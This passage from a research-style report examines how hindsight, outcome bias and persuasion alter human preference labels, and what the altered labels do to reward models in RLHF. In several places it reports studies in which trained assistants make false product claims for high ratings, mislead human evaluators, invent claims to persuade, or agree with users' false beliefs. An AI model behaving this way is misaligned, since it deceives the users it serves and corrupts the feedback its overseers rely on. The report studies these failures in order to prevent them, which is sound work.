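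Stronger labels can also hide disagreement. Suppose that 73 of 100 raters choose A and 27 choose B. The ordinary loss is lowest when the score gap is about 1, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to a prediction that 73% of raters will choose A. When the loss includes a margin, the best gap is about 1.6 if all 100 raters record "slightly better" for their choice and about 3.5 if they all record "much better". The same formula converts a gap of 3.5 to a prediction that 97% of raters will choose A, even though the split is still 73 to 27.

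When the loss is weighted by preference strength, a uniform increase in strength leaves the best gap at 1, because both sides gain weight equally. An uneven increase changes the gap: if the 73 raters learn that they are in the majority and move to "much better" while the other 27 stay at "slightly better", it rises to about 2.1, which corresponds to a predicted preference probability of 89%.

Averaging labels, as HelpSteer2 does, only partly protects against this. If three raters all record −1, the pair counts as a slight preference. If one rater moves to −3, the mean becomes −1.67, which rounds to −2, and the pair's weight doubles under the multiplied loss. The disagreement filter would keep the pair because the three labels are still within two points of one another.

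Ignoring strength would avoid these problems but could discard useful information. When Wang and colleagues started from a model that already predicted helpfulness scores, their multiplied loss still beat the ordinary loss on RewardBench (93.7 to 92.7). The margin loss did slightly better than the ordinary loss from that starting point (93.0), but no better when they trained the reward model from scratch. These comparisons used strengths that raters recorded under HelpSteer2's usual procedure, so they do not show how the multiplied or margin loss would perform if later information had inflated those strengths.

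NVIDIA was still collecting labels for preference strength in 2025, for HelpSteer3-Preference. Most developers publish too little about their labelling for us to know how many still train on strength. Researchers also use strength to decide which labels to keep. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, for example, tests reward models only on "much better" labels. With that filter, a close call could become a test item if a colleague's approval made the rater more confident.

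## How learning the outcome changes a rating

An outcome is often better evidence than a colleague's approval. Suppose a shopper wants an 8K television, and a store's chatbot recommends one that it says is 8K. The shopper buys it and gives the chatbot five stars, then learns that the television isn't 8K and lowers the rating to one star. This update is legitimate if the rating is meant to show whether the advice helped.

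The shopper's first rating was honest, but it measured a belief about the television that came from the chatbot. A developer who trains on such ratings rewards the chatbot for raising expectations, whether or not it tells the truth. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing raters a simulated outcome before they give feedback.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues start from the user's utility, which adds up how good the consequences of a conversation are and gives later consequences less weight. When the conversation ends, those consequences still lie ahead, so someone has to predict them. The researchers define two values that differ in who makes the prediction:

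foresight value = expected utility, given what the user believes after the conversation

hindsight value = expected utility, given what a world model predicts

A world model predicts the outcome of an action, such as buying a particular television. The developer can leave the conversation out of the model's prompt so that the assistant's claims do not affect the predictions. The claims can then change the hindsight value only by changing what the user does.

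Suppose a television with an incomplete specification has a 20% chance of being 8K. A suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1, and leaving without buying 0. An honest assistant mentions the doubt, and the shopper leaves. A dishonest one says that the television is definitely 8K, and the shopper, now 95% sure, buys it. The invented example gives these values:

| Value | After honest advice | After the false claim |
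|---|---|---|
| Foresight | 0 | 0.90 |
| Hindsight, if the world model predicts 20% | 0 | −0.60 |
| Hindsight, if it wrongly predicts 40% | 0 | −0.20 |
| Hindsight, if it wrongly predicts 60% | 0 | 0.20 |

Under foresight, training rewards the false claim because it raises the shopper's own estimate. Under hindsight, training does not reward the claim when the prediction is accurate, or even somewhat too optimistic. Liang and colleagues argue that the assistant has no incentive to distort an imperfect world model's predictions, because nothing the assistant tells the user can change them. But the last row shows that if the world model overrates a product badly enough, training still rewards the assistant for talking people into buying it.

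The simulation also has to run long enough. If the reward at each step can vary by 1, and each step counts 90% as much as the one before, the steps after step N can change a comparison by at most 0.9^(N+1) / (1 − 0.9), which is about 3.1 after ten steps and 0.05 after 50. A buyer can check a television's resolution within minutes, but the value of a data science course might take years to appear.

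Beliefs can also shape a label when nobody is trying to persuade the rater. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The cliff road is better only if the trained system will drive well enough to stay on it, so the label depends on how capable the rater expects the system to be. In the paper's human study, influencing people's beliefs about the system's abilities significantly changed their preferences.

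### Training on simulated outcomes

Liang and colleagues tested their method on online shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. In each, the assistant could see the price and eight features of each of three options, and the customer had to ask about them. Some features were unspecified, so an honest assistant would sometimes have to say it did not know.

The language model Llama-3.1-70B played the customer. It talked to two assistants, made its decisions and chose the assistant that had served it better. With immediate feedback, it chose before seeing how its decisions turned out. With hindsight, it saw a simulated outcome before choosing, so it was not revising an earlier label. The researchers collected 11,000 comparisons for each setting and used them to train smaller models as assistants.

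They measured true utility separately from satisfaction. An unsuitable purchase scored −1 and no purchase scored 0. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so overpaying lowered the score. The table shows the results for one assistant, Llama-2-7B, in the shop. Satisfaction is also on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
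|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, outcomes simulated by Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, outcomes simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Only unsuitable purchases score below 0, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated shoppers bought something without the feature they needed. They still gave the assistant nearly the highest possible rating. Under their instructions, a top rating meant that the information was clear and accurate, but shoppers who could not see the product details could not judge accuracy.

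Training on immediate feedback also raised satisfaction but lowered utility in the restaurant and course settings, while training on hindsight feedback raised utility. Some of the improvement carried over to other tasks. After hindsight training on shopping alone, an assistant based on Llama-3-8B scored 0.50 on tests of whether it made things up or could spot made-up content, up from 0.44 before training. After training on immediate feedback, it scored 0.43.

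These results come from partial hindsight, in which the rater learns about the chosen option but not about the others. Partial hindsight failed in one case where a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the assistant mentioned only the $950 one, and the customer bought it. The racks were adjustable, so nothing in the outcome showed the customer that they had overpaid by $180. Full hindsight, which Liang and colleagues call oracle hindsight, would have revealed the cheaper model, but people rarely learn that much about options they didn't choose.

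The researchers also checked their simulated customer against people. Thirty participants judged each of ten scenarios, and the majority preferred the same store as the language model every time. Ten scenarios are too few to show that the match is perfect, because a model that agreed with the majority in 75% of scenarios would still match all ten about 6% of the time. Comparing the model with the majority also hides how much the participants disagreed.

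### People who rated the same service twice

In the main human study, 200 people each completed one shopping task, half with an assistant trained on immediate feedback and half with one trained on partial hindsight. They could ask about prices and the feature they needed, and the assistant's answers came from a prepared set. They decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, while people who had bought nothing received no new information. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

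| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

Participants rated the two assistants about the same at first, but their ratings differed by more than a point after they learned the outcomes. For the assistant trained on immediate feedback, first ratings had no significant correlation with true utility, so a developer who collected only those ratings would have learned almost nothing about which conversations had helped.

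Participants rated the service before and after learning the outcome, so this is a direct test of later information, although they rated a single service instead of choosing between two outputs. The drop of 1.09 points is unlikely to be ordinary drift, because the average rating barely moved in the other group. A stricter test would include buyers who rated twice without learning anything in between. Participants lost no money on a bad purchase, so real buyers might react more strongly.

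The task was well suited to hindsight because the manufacturer had set the television's resolution before the assistant gave any advice, so raters who learned the outcome were checking a fact. Much advice is about events that nobody can be sure of beforehand, and learning how they turned out can make a rating less accurate.

### Hindsight bias

People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) describes how students read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814, and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Before estimating, some students read how the event had supposedly ended, though for most of them the ending was false. Students who read no ending gave the British a 33.8% chance of victory, while those who read that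 the British won gave them 57.2%. Across all the events, learning of an outcome raised its estimated probability by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

Raising an estimate after learning the outcome could be reasonable, since an outcome can reveal something about its causes. Fischhoff therefore told other students the outcome but asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who had not been told.

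Learning the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. One sentence in the account of the war described how British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who believed that the British had won rated its relevance at 5.78 out of 7, compared with 4.28 for students who did not know the outcome. Similarly, a shopper with the wrong television might decide that a vague phrase from the chatbot had been an obvious warning.

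A recalled forecast can be checked against the original, unlike a judgment people make by imagining they don't know the outcome. Fischhoff also describes a study of recall. Before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, people estimated the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they tried to remember their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not.

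Attempts to repeat the experiment on imagined ignorance have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replication studies, lists one success and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* by Seda and colleagues (2025), found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and an exploratory analysis combining all the comparisons found an effect of 0.12. The other failure is so similar to this one in topic and wording that it may come from the same data.

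*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports that researchers have found hindsight bias in many experiments and real settings, including medical diagnosis and court cases. Warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, though helping them reconstruct their earlier point of view might. Asking raters in the guidelines to ignore the outcome would therefore probably achieve little.

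Hindsight bias can also accompany real learning. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes a 2023 study in which people learned facts about things they had previously judged. They misremembered their earlier judgments as closer to the facts than they had been, but they made better estimates about new items.

### Good decisions with bad luck

A rater who knows the odds may still judge a decision by its result. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor decided to operate on a man with a painful heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. The decision's average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the doctor knew the same things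 in both versions.

Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count, and seven said no. Those seven still gave significantly higher ratings to decisions that turned out well. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The effect was between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations, depending on whether the doctor or the patient had made the decision. It was 0.64 among people who said outcomes should not count.

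Luck can also affect whom people trust next time. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, students imagined a classmate who twice chose a deck of cards for both of them, and a red card won them $20 each. One deck was ordinary and the other had an unknown mix of colours. In one version, the classmate tried the unknown deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. Of the 29 students who read that the classmate won both times, 13 became more willing to let the classmate choose again and one became less willing. Of the 29 who read about two losses, three became more willing and 12 less, even though switching made more sense after a loss, since a black card suggested that the unknown deck was poor.

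Suppose a rater compares two responses to a traveller who asks how to get to the airport on time. Response 1 recommends a train that arrives in time on 90% of days, and response 2 recommends a bus that does so on 70%. The traveller takes the train, which breaks down, and misses the flight. If the rater already knew both figures, the breakdown adds no new information about the advice, and response 1 is still better. If the rater switches to response 2 because of the breakdown, outcome bias has distorted the label.

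A rater who doesn't know the figures has a better excuse. Suppose this rater thought it equally likely that response 1 was sound advice, with a 90% chance of success, or careless advice, with a 50% chance. After the breakdown, the probability that the advice was sound is:

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.17

Given this evidence, the rater should lower their trust from 50% to 17%, even though bad luck has made the evidence misleading.

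Baron and Hershey draw the same distinction. They accept outcomes as evidence when the judge lacks information that the decision maker had, especially if the decision maker has a motive to hide it. The shopper was in that position, because the assistant could see product details that the shopper could not.

### When an outcome improves a label

Whether an outcome should count depends first on what the developer wants the label to measure. Missing the flight matters if the label records what happened to the user, but not if it measures how clearly the assistant wrote. If the label measures whether the assistant reasoned well from the available evidence, a rater who knows the odds of a breakdown should judge by those odds and ignore the fact that one occurred.

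The outcome must also be unaffected by the chatbot's persuasion. A television's resolution is the same whatever a chatbot claims. But if a chatbot tells someone that a supplement will give them more energy, their report of feeling energetic may partly reflect that claim. A simulated outcome has the same weakness if the world model receives the chatbot's claims as input and simulates the outcome as though they were true.

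Finally, there must be enough cases for luck to average out. The table shows how often the better advice would have more successes if travellers tried the train and the bus on the same number of days and the two succeeded or failed independently.

| Journeys by each route | Train succeeds more often | Equal | Bus succeeds more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 66% | 7% |
| 10 | 81% | 12% | 7% |
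| 25 | 95% | 3% | 2% |

A single pair of journeys usually doesn't show which advice is better, and sometimes the worse advice leads to the better outcome. A developer can simulate the journey as many times as they like, which is better than waiting for one real outcome, provided that the world model's probabilities are roughly right.

Luck can still affect ratings when raters see more of the outcome. With full hindsight, raters would have learned about the cheaper dishwasher, but they would also have learned that the bus happened to arrive on time. Baron and Hershey found that such knowledge affects ratings too. In one case, a man chose a certain $200 over an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his decision 15.1 on average when they learned that the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when they learned that it would have won.

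Raters who judge by results need far more cases to detect rare harms than to detect everyday successes and failures. If a piece of medical advice seriously injures one user in 100, there is a 37% chance that none of the first 100 users will be hurt this way, in which case the raters would have no reason to mark it down.

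## What altered labels do to a reward model

A justification, a colleague's vote or an unlucky outcome can lead a rater to change a label, but developers usually train the reward model on the final label alone. The harm to the model depends on how many labels changed and whether the changes favour particular responses.

### Random and directional changes

Suppose 55% of raters prefer response A to response B, and a software fault then reverses 30% of all the labels at random. Response A keeps 70% of its own labels and gains 30% of B's, so its share is:

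0.55 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.30 = 0.52

Now suppose there is no fault, but a justification persuades 30% of A's supporters to switch to B and has no effect on B's supporters. A's share is then:

0.55 × 0.70 = 0.385

The fault flipped 30% of the labels at random and left A ahead. The justification persuaded raters to change only 16.5% of the labels, but it put B ahead. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the best-fitting value of A's score minus B's is 0.20 for the original labels, 0.08 after the fault and −0.47 after the justification.

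Randomly flipping labels at any rate below 50% shrinks the gap between two responses without reversing it. If raters switch only from the preferred response, A, to the other, the order reverses once the share of A's supporters who switch exceeds 1 − 0.5/p, where p is A's original share of the labels. That is 9% of supporters for a pair split 55 to 45, and 44% for a pair split 90 to 10. Closely split pairs are therefore the easiest to reverse, and raters also seem most open to influence on them.

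Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* that a reward model can improve a language model even if the gaps between its scores are wrong, provided that it ranks the responses correctly.

If the justification pointed out a real error in A, the raters were right to switch and the new order is correct. The arithmetic is the same either way, so a developer can't tell from the labels whether the justification was sound.

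### Why more labels do not solve the problem

Collecting more labels reduces random error. The table shows how often a majority vote would favour A if raters voted independently.

| Number of raters | Original labels (55% for A) | After random flips (52%) | After persuasion (38.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 54% | 29% |
| 101 | 84% | 66% | 1% |
| 1,001 | Over 99% | 90% | Under 0.1% |

A developer can overcome the random flips with more raters, although detecting a lead of 2 percentage points over an even split takes about six times as many raters as detecting a lead of 5. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a test with 300,000 labels drawn at random from Bradley-Terry probabilities, 33.6% of which differed from the labels a noiseless rater would have given. The results still followed the trend found with noiseless labels, though a little less closely. The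 researchers suspect that it takes more comparisons to average out the noise.

After the persuasion, a larger vote only makes the reversal more certain, even if the raters never spoke to one another.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make the same point about working conditions. They suggest that distressing work might shift what raters prefer. If 20% of labels come from distressed raters, and their preference for one kind of response rises by 15 percentage points, the overall preference rises by 3 points, whether there are 100 raters or 10,000. Correlation between the raters makes the shift harder to measure precisely but doesn't change its average size. The figures are illustrative, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no data on whether raters' preferences do shift.

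A shared influence may also affect only some pairs. Suppose a misleading justification accompanies 10% of pairs, and fewer than half of the raters who read it choose the better response. As more raters vote, the majority gets nearly all of those pairs wrong, so its error rate cannot fall much below 10%. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that, with unlimited voters, the chance of a wrong majority equals the chance that shared circumstances push each voter's accuracy below 50%. Influences that lower accuracy but leave it above 50% only slow the vote's convergence on the right answer.

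Panels of AI judges already show shared errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that all nine judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. More varied judges may not be enough, since *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate shared errors. Human raters might share fewer errors than AI models, but a justification they all read gives them a common source of error.

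### Training reward models on reversed labels

In an experiment separate from the one in which people justified swapped responses, Wu randomly flipped labels in a real preference dataset from Anthropic. It had 160,800 pairs for training and 8,552 for testing. Wu reversed 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the training labels and trained two reward models on each version, DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion). The test labels stayed the same.

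Wu measured accuracy as the share of test pairs in which the reward model scored the rater's chosen response higher, and the score margin as the average amount by which the chosen response outscored the other. Wu estimated from a fitted curve that the margin halved at 16.3% corruption for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. DeBERTa's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points at 10% corruption, 2.5 points at 20% and 4.5 points at 30%. At 50% it fell by 17.4 points, to the level of guessing. A developer who monitored only accuracy could easily miss 10% corruption.

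A reward model's margins can halve without the model ranking any pair wrongly, and it should become less confident when its labels become less consistent. If 90% of raters agree about a pair, reversing 16.3% of their labels at random lowers the best-fitting margin from 2.20 to 1.21. Wu found that high-confidence correct predictions fell from 39% of test pairs to almost none at 50% corruption, while high-confidence errors did not increase. Directional label changes could produce confident errors because they consistently favour the wrong response.

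The small drop in accuracy understates how much the rankings changed. With 10% of labels reversed, DeBERTa ranked about 11% of test pairs differently from a model trained on the original labels, but its new errors and new correct answers mostly cancelled out. Some of this disagreement may not come from the reversed labels, since two models trained on identical labels can also differ. DeBERTa's accuracy also started only about 17 points above chance, so losing 4.5 points with 30% of labels reversed removed about a quarter of that advantage.

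### Close pairs and clear pairs

Wu also reversed 30% of the labels selectively. Reversing labels on the closest pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both kinds of model, while reversing them on the clearest pairs left it largely intact. DeBERTa ranked 40% of test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels when the closest pairs were reversed, and 23% when the clearest pairs were. If later information mostly changes labels on close pairs, those changes could do more harm than the same number of random reversals.

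The reason for this difference is unclear. Wu suggests that close calls contribute most to what a reward model learns. That is true when the labels are correct, since the gradient is then largest for pairs that the model can't yet separate. But the gradient is even larger when a label contradicts a clear preference. If the model scores A two points above B and the label favours B, the gradient is 0.88, compared with 0.50 for a pair with equal scores. By that reasoning, reversing the clear pairs should have done more damage. Wu does not specify how the experiment measured closeness, and the dataset lists only a chosen and a rejected response for each pair. The result needs replication before developers rely on it.

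Experiments with simulated robots offer partial support. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026, *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*) reversed labels on the pairs that the reward model could least separate, and compared the results with those from the same number of random flips. At a flip rate of 30%, a simulated runner called HalfCheetah averaged 182 after the close-pair flips and 473 after the random ones. A simulated walker showed the opposite pattern, averaging 498 after the close-pair flips and 363 after the random ones. Each average covers only five runs, and the scores varied widely.

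### Choosing from 64 responses

Wu also tested how the flipped labels affected a reward model's choice among a language model's responses. The language model wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model picked the response it scored highest from sets of up to 64. A reward model trained on the original labels then graded the picks. With unaltered labels, picking from 64 responses raised the grade by 0.335. The gain shrank as more labels were flipped and disappeared at 50%.

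Labels reversed half the time carry no information about which response raters preferred, so the result at 50% was inevitable. The decline at lower rates is more informative, but another reward model graded the picks. The experiment therefore shows how far the picks departed from that model's ranking, not how much worse people would have found them.

Wu also points out that every corrupted reward model gave higher scores as the number of candidates grew, which could give a developer a false impression of progress. This would happen with any scorer, even a random one, because the highest of 64 scores tends to be higher than the highest of 32. A rise in the reward model's own scores is therefore not evidence that the responses have improved.

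Wu set the flip rates and reversed the labels artificially, so the experiment does not estimate how often later information flips real labels. The 16.3% figure is also not a threshold below which influence is safe. The original labels already contained errors, which Wu puts at roughly 10–15%, and the artificial flips came on top of those. Developers typically use larger reward models, which may tolerate more random noise, and use them to train language models over many steps instead of picking once from a fixed set.

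But large errors in real datasets can go unnoticed. Wu cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half the examples, but people found the bug only through manual inspection, months after the dataset's release.

### How training amplifies a bias

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains mathematically how a bias among raters can become a stronger bias in a language model. It compares responses that agree with a user's false belief to responses that correct it. The bias comes from what raters like, not from later information, but much of the mathematics would also apply to a justification that shifts labels in one direction.

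The first step is from labels to scores. For each pair of an agreeing and a correcting response, Shapira and colleagues take the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing one:

log-odds = ln(P / (1 − P))

If raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, the reward model will score agreeing responses higher on average exactly when the log-odds of raters choosing the agreeing response, averaged across pairs, are positive. The average can be negative even if raters favour agreement on most pairs. Suppose they choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in two pairs and 5% of the time in a third. The log-odds are 0.41, 0.41 and −2.94, with an average of −0.71, so the reward model will favour corrections overall.

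The second step is from scores to behaviour. Developers usually train a language model to raise its score while penalising it for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, training changes the odds of giving response A rather than B as follows:

new odds = old odds × e^(β × score gap)

A larger β makes training put more weight on the score and less on staying close to the original model. The table applies this formula to the earlier example. It assumes that the model was equally likely to give A or B before training and that β is 10, an illustrative value.

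| Labels used for training | Share favouring A | Score gap | Chance of A after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 0.20 | 88% |
| After random flips | 52% | 0.08 | 69% |
| After persuasion | 38.5% | −0.47 | 1% |

Training turns a slight preference into a strong habit even with the original labels. The random flips weaken that habit, and the persuasion creates an even stronger one in the opposite direction.

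If the original model almost never agrees with a false belief, scoring agreement modestly higher will have little effect because there is little agreement to amplify. But strong optimisation can increase agreement even when corrections score higher on average, if a few agreeing responses have exceptionally high scores.

Shapira and colleagues tested the theory with public reward models and questions where the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring response from increasingly large sets, agreement with the wrong answer became more common on those questions and less common on the others. Because the experiment began with finished reward models, it does not establish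 which labels caused the bias.

The researchers also derived a correction that subtracts just enough from the score of agreeing responses to stop training from making agreement more common. It requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and they did not test it in training. A similar penalty for persuasion would be harder to apply because it would require distinguishing a misleading argument from a clear explanation of a real error.

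### When persuasion wins labels

Suppose two responses contain the same wrong answer, but one adds a confident explanation that persuades most raters. A reward model trained on their labels may learn to give such explanations higher scores, and a language model trained on those scores will produce more of them. As in the earlier example of long responses, the next raters' labels can reinforce the pattern.

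What the reward model learns depends on which text it scores. If the response includes the explanation, the reward model can directly reward the explanation's tone, length or apparent expertise. If a separate model writes the explanation and the reward model scores only the responses, it can't reward the explanation's wording, but it may learn to favour the kinds of response that the separate model tends to defend. Training that separate model to win raters' agreement would reward persuasion directly.

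*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that RLHF with an imperfect reward can teach a model to persuade human evaluators even when it is wrong. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), researchers rewarded a language model solely for changing a simulated listener's belief. On one set of test games with a stubborn listener, the model made up about one claim per game before training and more than six after 100 training steps. Preference labels usually reward other qualities too, such as accuracy, so ordinary training should create a weaker incentive to invent evidence.

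### Losses designed for noisy labels

Researchers have developed training losses that tolerate wrong labels. Many of them modify Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. The simplest corrections assume that every label has the same known chance of being flipped, ε. If p is the true share of raters who prefer A, its recorded share is:

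recorded share = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

A developer who knows that ε is 0.30 and sees 52% of labels for A can recover the true 55%. Applying the same correction to the 38.5% that remain after persuasion gives 21%, which is even further from the truth. This happens because the correction assumes that labels flipped at random in both directions, while persuasion moved them only from A to B.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) lets the chance of a flip vary from pair to pair. Its method, FA-DPO, estimates that chance from features such as the lengths of the two responses and how hard they are for a language model to predict. This is more realistic, since raters probably make more mistakes on long or confusing responses. But the method still uses the same flip rate in both directions for each pair, and its features don't depend on which response is which. If the true share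 is 55%, any flip rate from 0 to 100% gives a recorded share between 45% and 55%, so none can produce 38.5%.

FA-DPO could still rank A first, but only if it estimated that at least 61.5% of the labels for this pair had flipped, when 16.5% actually had. In practice, it might treat the labels as a real preference for B. Xu and colleagues prove that training with their loss gives the same result as training on clean labels if the model of flips is accurate, but persuasion in one direction makes that model inaccurate.

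Xu and colleagues simulated label flips that depended on features of each pair, then trained FA-DPO to estimate the flips from response length. With 40% of labels flipped in UltraFeedback, a small model trained with FA-DPO ranked 70.8% of clean test pairs correctly, compared with 54.1% for the next best method and 51.9% for ordinary DPO. The improvement in its written responses was much smaller. An AI judge preferred them to the original model's responses 69.8% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the next best method. FA-DPO is useful when flips follow a pattern it can represent, but these experiments didn't test persuasion towards one response.

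Nishimori and colleagues avoid estimating the flip rate by using a symmetric loss, in which the penalties for the two possible labels always add up to the same constant, K. If ℓ is the penalty for the correct label, the penalty for the flipped label is K − ℓ, and the expected penalty is:

(1 − ε)ℓ + ε(K − ℓ) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ + εK

For any flip rate below 50%, the model that minimises ℓ also minimises this total. Random flips therefore don't change which model is best, but they make it harder to find with limited data.

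The guarantee depends on flip rates being unrelated to the content of the responses. Random ordering can cancel a tendency to choose the response on the left, but not the effect of a justification for B, which favours B on either side of the screen. If 61.5% of the final labels favour B, a reward model trained with a symmetric loss will still rank B first.

Other methods look for individual labels that seem wrong. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each label a weight between 0 and 1. A label that agrees with the partly trained model keeps its full weight, and one that strongly contradicts it loses weight or counts in the opposite direction. This can work when most labels are accurate, because the model then has a sound basis for identifying the wrong ones. If persuasion has biased the first round of training, the method may treat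 the remaining accurate labels as wrong.

Close calls limit any method of this kind. Luo and colleagues calculate the lowest possible error rate for someone who knows the true Bradley-Terry gap and has to decide from one label whether it has flipped. If flipped and unflipped labels are equally common, the error rate is:

1 / (1 + e^|gap|)

The error rate is 10% for a pair split 90 to 10, but 45% for a pair split 55 to 45, which is barely better than guessing. Developers with one label per pair are therefore unlikely to identify altered labels where raters are easiest to influence.

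In a test that randomly flipped 10% to 30% of the labels, a language model trained with the method won 53.4% to 55.1% of comparisons with a model trained by ordinary DPO on unflipped labels. A model trained by ordinary DPO on the flipped labels won only 45.9% at the lowest flip rate and 34.5% at the highest. But the method flagged only about 30% of the flips, and at least half of the labels it flagged were correct. It also won 52.8% of comparisons when no flips were added, so some of its advantage probably came from something other than finding the artificial errors.

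Luo and colleagues simulated something closer to directional influence by making label flips depend on a feature unrelated to the true preference. These flips biased the direction that ordinary DPO learned. The average angle between the learned and true preferences was 0.591 for ordinary DPO, 0.566 for the new method, and 0.153 for training on correct labels. The new method was the best of those tested but removed little of the directional error.

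Filtering out suspicious labels has also had mixed results. Li and colleagues compared a filtering method called RIME with three methods that have no explicit filter, using several kinds of label flips. RIME was the best method in 6% of the HalfCheetah comparisons, 37% of those with the walker and 44% of those with a four-legged robot. A method no better than the other three would be best 25% of the time, so filtering performed poorly on HalfCheetah but may have helped on the other two tasks.

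A more flexible loss could use separate rates for switches in each direction:

recorded share = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

Here a is the share of A's supporters who switch to B, and b is the share of B's supporters who switch to A. Setting p to 0.55, a to 0.30 and b to 0 gives the recorded 38.5%. So does setting p to 0.385 and both switching rates to 0, which would mean A never had majority support. The final labels fit both explanations equally well. To tell them apart, a developer would need other evidence, such as the raters' first labels or labels from comparable raters who never saw the justification.

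## Procedures that preserve and test the first judgment

A platform can preserve raters' first labels by collecting judgments in stages. A developer can then see whether response A lost its majority after raters read a justification or never had a majority.

### A labelling procedure in stages

1. The rater reads the prompt and both responses, then records a preference label and a confidence rating. The screen shows no critique, suggested answer or colleague's label.
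2. The platform locks this first label. The rater can still have a change of mind, but the new label goes into a new record and nobody can edit the old one.
3. The platform shows new evidence without a conclusion, such as a line from one response or a web page that bears on a factual claim. The rater records a label and confidence again.
4. The platform shows any verdicts, such as a model's preference or a colleague's label. The rater records a revised label and confidence, with a short reason for changing or keeping the label.
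5. The platform stores every label with the time and an exact copy of what the rater had seen.

For the pancake recipe that really does list only two eggs, the stored record might look like this:

| | First label | After evidence | After verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 10:02 | 10:04 | 10:05 |
| Information shown | Prompt and both responses | The two ingredient lists | "The model prefers response 2" |
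| Label | Response 1 slightly better | Response 2 better | Response 2 better |
| Confidence | 60% | 85% | 85% |
| Reason | None requested | None requested | "Response 1 didn't double the eggs" |

The rater switched before seeing the model's verdict, so the verdict can't have caused the switch. Without the middle stage, the developer would have only the rater's stated reason, and people are poor judges of what has influenced them. The platform asks for a reason whether or not the label changes, because Beck and colleagues found that annotators rejected fewer suggestions when rejecting one took extra work.

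The first screen should also offer "can't tell" as an answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* found that access to AI advice nearly eliminated people's willingness to suspend judgment, even though the advice was usually wrong. Paying them for accuracy restored only a little of that willingness. If raters can express doubt only after reading a verdict, they may rarely do so, and the developer loses a sign that the pair is hard to judge.

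Duolingo, the language-learning company, has used part of this procedure. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes how Duolingo's annotators labelled short texts by what they reveal about the speaker, such as gender or age. The annotators judged each text before seeing any model's answer, and a senior expert then reviewed some of the cases where annotator and model disagreed. The researchers also compared the new labels with labels Duolingo had kept from an earlier round. For gender, agreement (Cohen's kappa) was above 0.9 in Japanese and Italian but below 0.1 in English and Chinese.

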